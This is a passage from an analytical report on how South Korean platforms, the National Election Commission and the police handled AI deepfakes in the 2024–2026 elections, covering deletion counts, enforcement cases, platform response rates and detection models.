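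Reporting channels changed more. Since 7 July 2026, an amended Information and Communications Network Act has let anyone report false or manipulated information to large online services, which must have a policy for dealing with it. The regulator designated nine such services, including Naver, Kakao, Daum and Nate, according to Lee's *Two Months Since the False and Manipulated Information Act Took Effect* (2026). These services must now provide a reporting channel like the one SK Communications had only planned in March 2024.

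KISO's guideline for these rules lets members delete or block a post, limit its reach or add a warning. Both the person who reported a post and the person who published it can appeal. Members must also publish results every six months; the companies promised no such reporting in 2024. Like Kakao's 2024 deletion promise, the guideline does not cover private messages.

KISO published its first rulings on 2 September 2026. Members had referred 27 cases, of which four were dropped after the post was deleted or a member temporarily blocked it for defamation. KISO found that none of the other 23 met its definition of false or manipulated information. Nineteen of the 27 were reviews, promotions or product information. KISO did not disclose how many cases came from each platform. The rules had taken effect a month after the local elections, so these cases are weak evidence of how members would treat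 a campaign deepfake.

The cases illustrate the difficulty with the word "malicious" in the 2024 declaration. KISO's guideline applies to false or manipulated content only if the publisher knew this, intended harm or unfair gain, and infringed someone's rights or the public interest. Some of the cases involved images that appeared to be AI-made, and KISO took no action on them because it could not confirm intent or harm.

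## What the election commission's figures show

The three companies did not promise to publish how many deepfakes they removed, so the main public figures on deepfakes in the 2024 election come from the National Election Commission (NEC). Between 29 January, when the ban took effect, and 16 February, the NEC found 129 posts that broke the law by campaigning with deepfakes, The Korea Times and Maeil Business Newspaper reported. By the end of the election, the total was 388.

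### What the 388 posts are

Newspapers describe the figure of 388 in two ways. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos* reports it as the number of deepfake videos that the NEC asked platforms to delete. *Over 10,000 ‘AI·deepfake illegal election materials’ proliferated during the presidential election* (Ahn, 2026) cites the Ministry of the Interior and Safety and reports it as the number of illegal videos and images detected online. Both probably refer to the same list, because the NEC routinely requests the deletion of unlawful posts that it detects.

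NEC data that a lawmaker released in 2026, discussed below, support this. They show 10,898 deepfake posts across four elections, which is exactly 388 plus the 10,510 reported for the 2025 presidential election. That leaves none for the two elections of 2022, although faked endorsements by Yoon circulated that year. The NEC therefore seems to count only violations of the deepfake provisions, which did not exist in 2022.

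Neither newspaper breaks the 388 down by platform or by what happened to the people who posted. But the NEC filed its first complaint under the ban in May 2025, so it reported no one to investigators under the ban during the 2024 election.

The NEC found the first 129 posts in 19 days, or about 6.8 a day. The average over all 73 days from the start of the ban to the vote was 5.3, so the rate after 16 February was only about 4.8. A rise would be expected, since campaigning intensifies as a vote approaches. Officials had just begun looking for deepfakes, so the early count may have included a backlog of posts that had been online for weeks. The threat of prison may also have deterred some people.

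The joint declaration is a weaker explanation because the companies adopted it on 8 March, 20 days into the 54-day period after 16 February. The two totals also do not separate the days before the declaration from the days after it.

Even a daily series would not measure what the pledges prevented. If Naver deleted a fake after a user's complaint and before NEC staff saw it, the post never entered the count. The count also excludes any images that Nate's name filter blocked from being generated. But Kakao's reporting channel sent users to the NEC, so the better it worked, the more deletion requests there would have been. The total of 388 is compatible with diligent portals, but also with idle portals and an NEC that missed most of the fakes.

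### From 388 to 10,510

The count for the 2025 presidential election was 27 times as high as in 2024, and the count for the 2026 local elections nearly reached that level before the campaign ended. Korea JoongAng Daily reported 8,832 deletion requests by 20 May, Digital Today (2026) reported 9,956 by 25 May, and the Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations* reported 10,319 by 27 May.

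| Election | Counted up to | Deepfake posts | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Assembly, 10 April 2024 | 16 February 2024 | 129 | 6.8 |
| National Assembly, 10 April 2024 | End of the election | 388 | 5.3 |
| Presidential, 3 June 2025 | End of the election | 10,510 | About 115 to 190 |
| Local, 3 June 2026 | 20 May 2026 | 8,832 | About 115 |
| Local, 3 June 2026 | 27 May 2026 | 10,319 | About 123 |

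The lower average for 2025 is calculated over the full 90-day period, and the higher one from 9 April, on the assumption that the NEC found all the posts after it set up special teams that day. The 2026 averages are based on the assumption that counting began with the ban on 5 March. They would be lower if the NEC also counted unlabelled deepfakes from before that date, which the labelling rule covered.

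The total number of requests grew by about 212 a day between 20 and 27 May 2026. At that pace, it would have reached about 11,800 by the vote. This is an estimate, not an NEC figure, but just 192 more requests in the last week would have been enough to pass the 2025 total.

Better and more popular AI tools are one obvious cause of the rise after 2024. According to the legal newspaper 한국법률일보, the NEC warned voters about AI-made campaign material in April 2025 and cited the fashion for profile pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio, as a sign that anyone could now make such images easily. The NEC also told voters that they could break the law by posting an AI-made image or voice of a candidate with a message of support, which many people who had never edited a video could now do in a minute.

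But the NEC was also searching more intensively. The special teams of April 2025 worked at its headquarters and in the city and provincial commissions. From December 2025, a response team of about 440 people monitored social media and portals and requested deletions. NEC officials also gave the portals a strict reading of the ban in April 2025. If staff had been more lenient in 2024, the count would have risen without any change in what people posted.

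Deletion orders can rise sharply without generative AI, as figures from before the deepfake ban show. Open Net obtained the number of online posts of all kinds that election commissions ordered platforms to delete. For National Assembly elections, the commissions ordered 1,726 deletions in 2012, 17,010 in 2016 and 53,716 in 2020, a 31-fold increase in eight years. For presidential elections, they ordered 7,159 in 2012, 40,222 in 2017 and 86,639 in 2022. Open Net regards this as growing censorship, because the commissions can order the removal of posts critical of candidates without a judge's review.

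The same figures suggest that comparing an Assembly election directly with a presidential one is misleading. Each presidential election in Open Net's series produced between 1.6 and 4.1 times as many deletion orders as the Assembly election before it. If deepfakes followed that pattern, the type of election would explain part of the 27-fold increase and leave a rise of between 7-fold and 17-fold. That is still a large rise for fourteen months, and it probably took both easier tools and more monitoring to produce it. The totals don't show how much each contributed. To measure that, the NEC would have to search the same sites for the same number of hours at each election.

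### Did the portals delete what the NEC asked them to?

In February 2026 Jung Heeyong, a People Power Party lawmaker, released NEC data that allow a better test of the portals, but only of their response to deletion requests. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight*, the NEC detected 251,379 unlawful posts across the presidential and local elections of 2022, the Assembly election of 2024 and the presidential election of 2025. Unlawfully published opinion polls made up 70% of them. Deepfakes made up about 4%, fewer than false information (33,890 posts) or slander of candidates (14,044).

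The data therefore mostly concern how sites handled opinion polls, and half of the elections took place before the joint declaration. However, the data do separate portals from other platforms.

| Platform | Posts detected | Still online | Share still online, from these counts | Share still online, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News outlets' websites | 108,255 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
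| Facebook and Instagram | 79,671 | 8,338 | 10.5% | 9.5% |
| Portals, including their blogs and communities | 47,922 | At most 1,191 | At most 2.5% | Not given |
| X | 11,615 | 1,374 | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| YouTube | 2,503 | 202 | 8.1% | 7% |
| TikTok | 1,483 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The portals left up at most about 2.5% of the posts the NEC found on them. Of the 11,105 posts still online, some after nearly four years, 9,914 were on Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube. The other 1,191 were on news sites, portals and TikTok, and the 2.5% figure assumes that all of them were on portals. If the three groups had left posts up at equal rates, the share would be about 0.8%.

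The published numbers contain errors, so these percentages are approximate. The platform counts add up to 251,449, which is 70 more than the stated total. The published shares are also lower than those calculated from the counts, and would fit platform totals 10 to 15% larger than the ones given. If the shares are right and the counts of undeleted posts are wrong, up to 2,165 posts, or 4.5%, could have remained on portals. That is still less than half the published rate for Facebook and Instagram, so the portals have the better record whichever numbers are correct.

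Domestic platforms took 3.5 days on average to delete a post, against 13.6 days for overseas ones, but even 3.5 days could be too slow just before an election. At that average, a portal that received a request at noon on the Sunday before the 2024 vote would have removed the post at the end of Wednesday, election day, after the polls had closed. However, a few posts that stayed up for months would raise the average sharply, and portals may have removed deepfakes faster than they removed opinion polls. The domestic average presumably also includes news outlets' own sites, which had more than twice as many violations as the portals.

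Jung used the data to argue for stricter rules on global platforms, and the data support that argument. They are weaker evidence about the pledges, because the law required platforms to delete posts at the NEC's request. The newspaper also gives no separate rates for 2024 to compare with 2022.

Portals hosted 19% of the posts detected. If deepfakes were distributed across sites in the same way, about 74 of the 388 deepfake posts in 2024 would have been on Naver, Daum, Nate and similar sites. The real number could be quite different, since there is little reason to expect fake videos and opinion polls to appear on the same sites. But it was probably small enough for a few moderators to handle, so volume would not have been a good reason for delay in 2024.

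### Three cases that reporters called the first

The NEC's sanctions are harder to follow than its deletion requests, because news reports describe three different cases as the first under the deepfake provisions. All three came after the 2024 election.

On 29 May 2025, five days before the presidential election, the NEC filed the first complaint under the 90-day ban, asking investigators to look into three YouTube channel operators. The Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering* reported that they had allegedly posted images of candidates in prison uniforms inside cells on online community boards, 35 times in all. They were also suspected of publishing ten videos in which AI-generated newsreaders promoted or attacked particular candidates. The main targets were Lee Jae-myung and Kim Moon-soo, the candidates of the two largest parties.

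The second case involved the labelling rule. In December 2025 a local branch of the NEC in North Gyeongsang Province fined two people 5 million won each for not disclosing that their material for the 2026 local elections was AI-made. MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) presents this as the first enforcement of the 2023 rules, but "first reported fine" is more accurate. A narrow definition of enforcement could exclude the case from May, because that was a complaint, which only asks investigators to act, while an election commission can impose an administrative fine itself.

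On 9 February 2026 the NEC filed a complaint against Park Seong-jin, who was seeking the Democratic Party's nomination for mayor of Nam District in Ulsan. He had posted a fake news report in which an AI-made anchor said *TIME* magazine had selected him as the person to lead the district. He withdrew two weeks later. Korea JoongAng Daily calls the complaint the first report to the police since the deepfake provisions became law, but that is wrong if the complaint of May 2025 counts. OECD's *First Legal Action in South Korea Against Deepfake Election Misinformation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, says only that he was the first to be reported for a deepfake containing false information meant to mislead voters. He also appears to have been the first candidate to face a complaint. The ban did not apply until 5 March, so the complaint must have rested on other provisions,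 most likely the one that punishes false statements in unlabelled deepfakes.

Such cases are rare compared with deletions. By 20 May 2026, the authorities had made 8,832 deletion requests, two criminal complaints and one request for an investigation, and had issued 32 warnings. The complaints, investigation request and warnings were all for conduct they considered intentional or malicious, and amount to one sanction for roughly every 250 posts. Some malicious posters will have escaped sanction because nobody could identify them, but the authorities still seem to have considered most of the posts unlawful but not malicious. The joint declaration covered only malicious deepfakes. If the posts of 2024 were similar, the companies could have kept their promise while leaving most of them up until the NEC requested their deletion.

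The police, who keep a separate count, had caught 51 people in 32 deepfake cases by election day in 2026, according to the Asia Business Daily's *From Deepfakes to Assault*. Sixteen cases involved altered video, fifteen involved still images and one involved a voice, so watermarks on image generators such as Karlo are more relevant than people worried about fake videos might think.

The final police figures came out on 4 December 2026, the day after the time limit for prosecution expired. Police had investigated 87 people over deepfakes in the local elections and referred 26 of them for prosecution, according to *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가* (최, 2026). In the 2025 presidential election they had investigated 26 and referred three. The number investigated more than tripled while deletion requests stayed at a similar level, but this is weak evidence that people behaved worse, because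 the 2026 election was the first in which the police had sole responsibility for investigating election crimes, and they investigated twice as many people for all such crimes as in the previous local elections.

### What the NEC could not see, and what it should perhaps have ignored

For the 2026 elections, the NEC used a detection program called Aegis, which the National Forensic Service developed with the Korea Electronics Technology Institute. The Ministry of the Interior and Safety also announced a detection model developed with the forensic service, which may be the same program or a related one. Ahn explains that the ministry's model examines both the whole video and particular areas, such as the face, for traces of manipulation. Officials combined the five best models from a competition that drew 268 teams, Digital Today reported. Accuracy rose from 76% to 92% for a single model and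 to 97% for the combination.

Even a highly accurate detector needs human checks. If the NEC ran 1,000 videos, 50 of them fake, through a detector that is right 92% of the time for both real and fake videos, it would find 46 of the fakes but also flag 76 of the 950 real videos. Most of the videos it flagged would be real. At 97% accuracy, it would find 48 or 49 fakes and wrongly flag about 28 real videos. The ministry's model cannot have caused the jump in 2025, because the government first used it in an election in 2026.

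Detectors don't help with posts that officials never see, and an NEC official told Korea JoongAng Daily that there were limits to finding content in closed spaces such as KakaoTalk group chats. Kakao's promise to delete content did not cover private chats, so in 2024 a fake that spread through them could be missing from the NEC's count and fall outside the pledge. Neither the count nor the pledge would show how many voters had watched it.

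The opposite complaint is that the NEC acts against too many posts. Supporters object when their own posts are targeted, and some politicians argue that AI makes campaigning much cheaper and that it is unrealistic to police everything fans make on their own. An image from May 2026, for example, showed a man from behind, in a Rebuilding Korea Party jacket, carrying shopping bags through a traditional market. He looked like Cho Kuk, who was running in a parliamentary by-election, and thousands of people viewed the image before it emerged that AI had made it. Cho's campaign denied any involvement. The image could mislead voters about whether he had visited a market, which is much less serious than a faked confession to bribery, but each would count as one post in a total of deletion requests.
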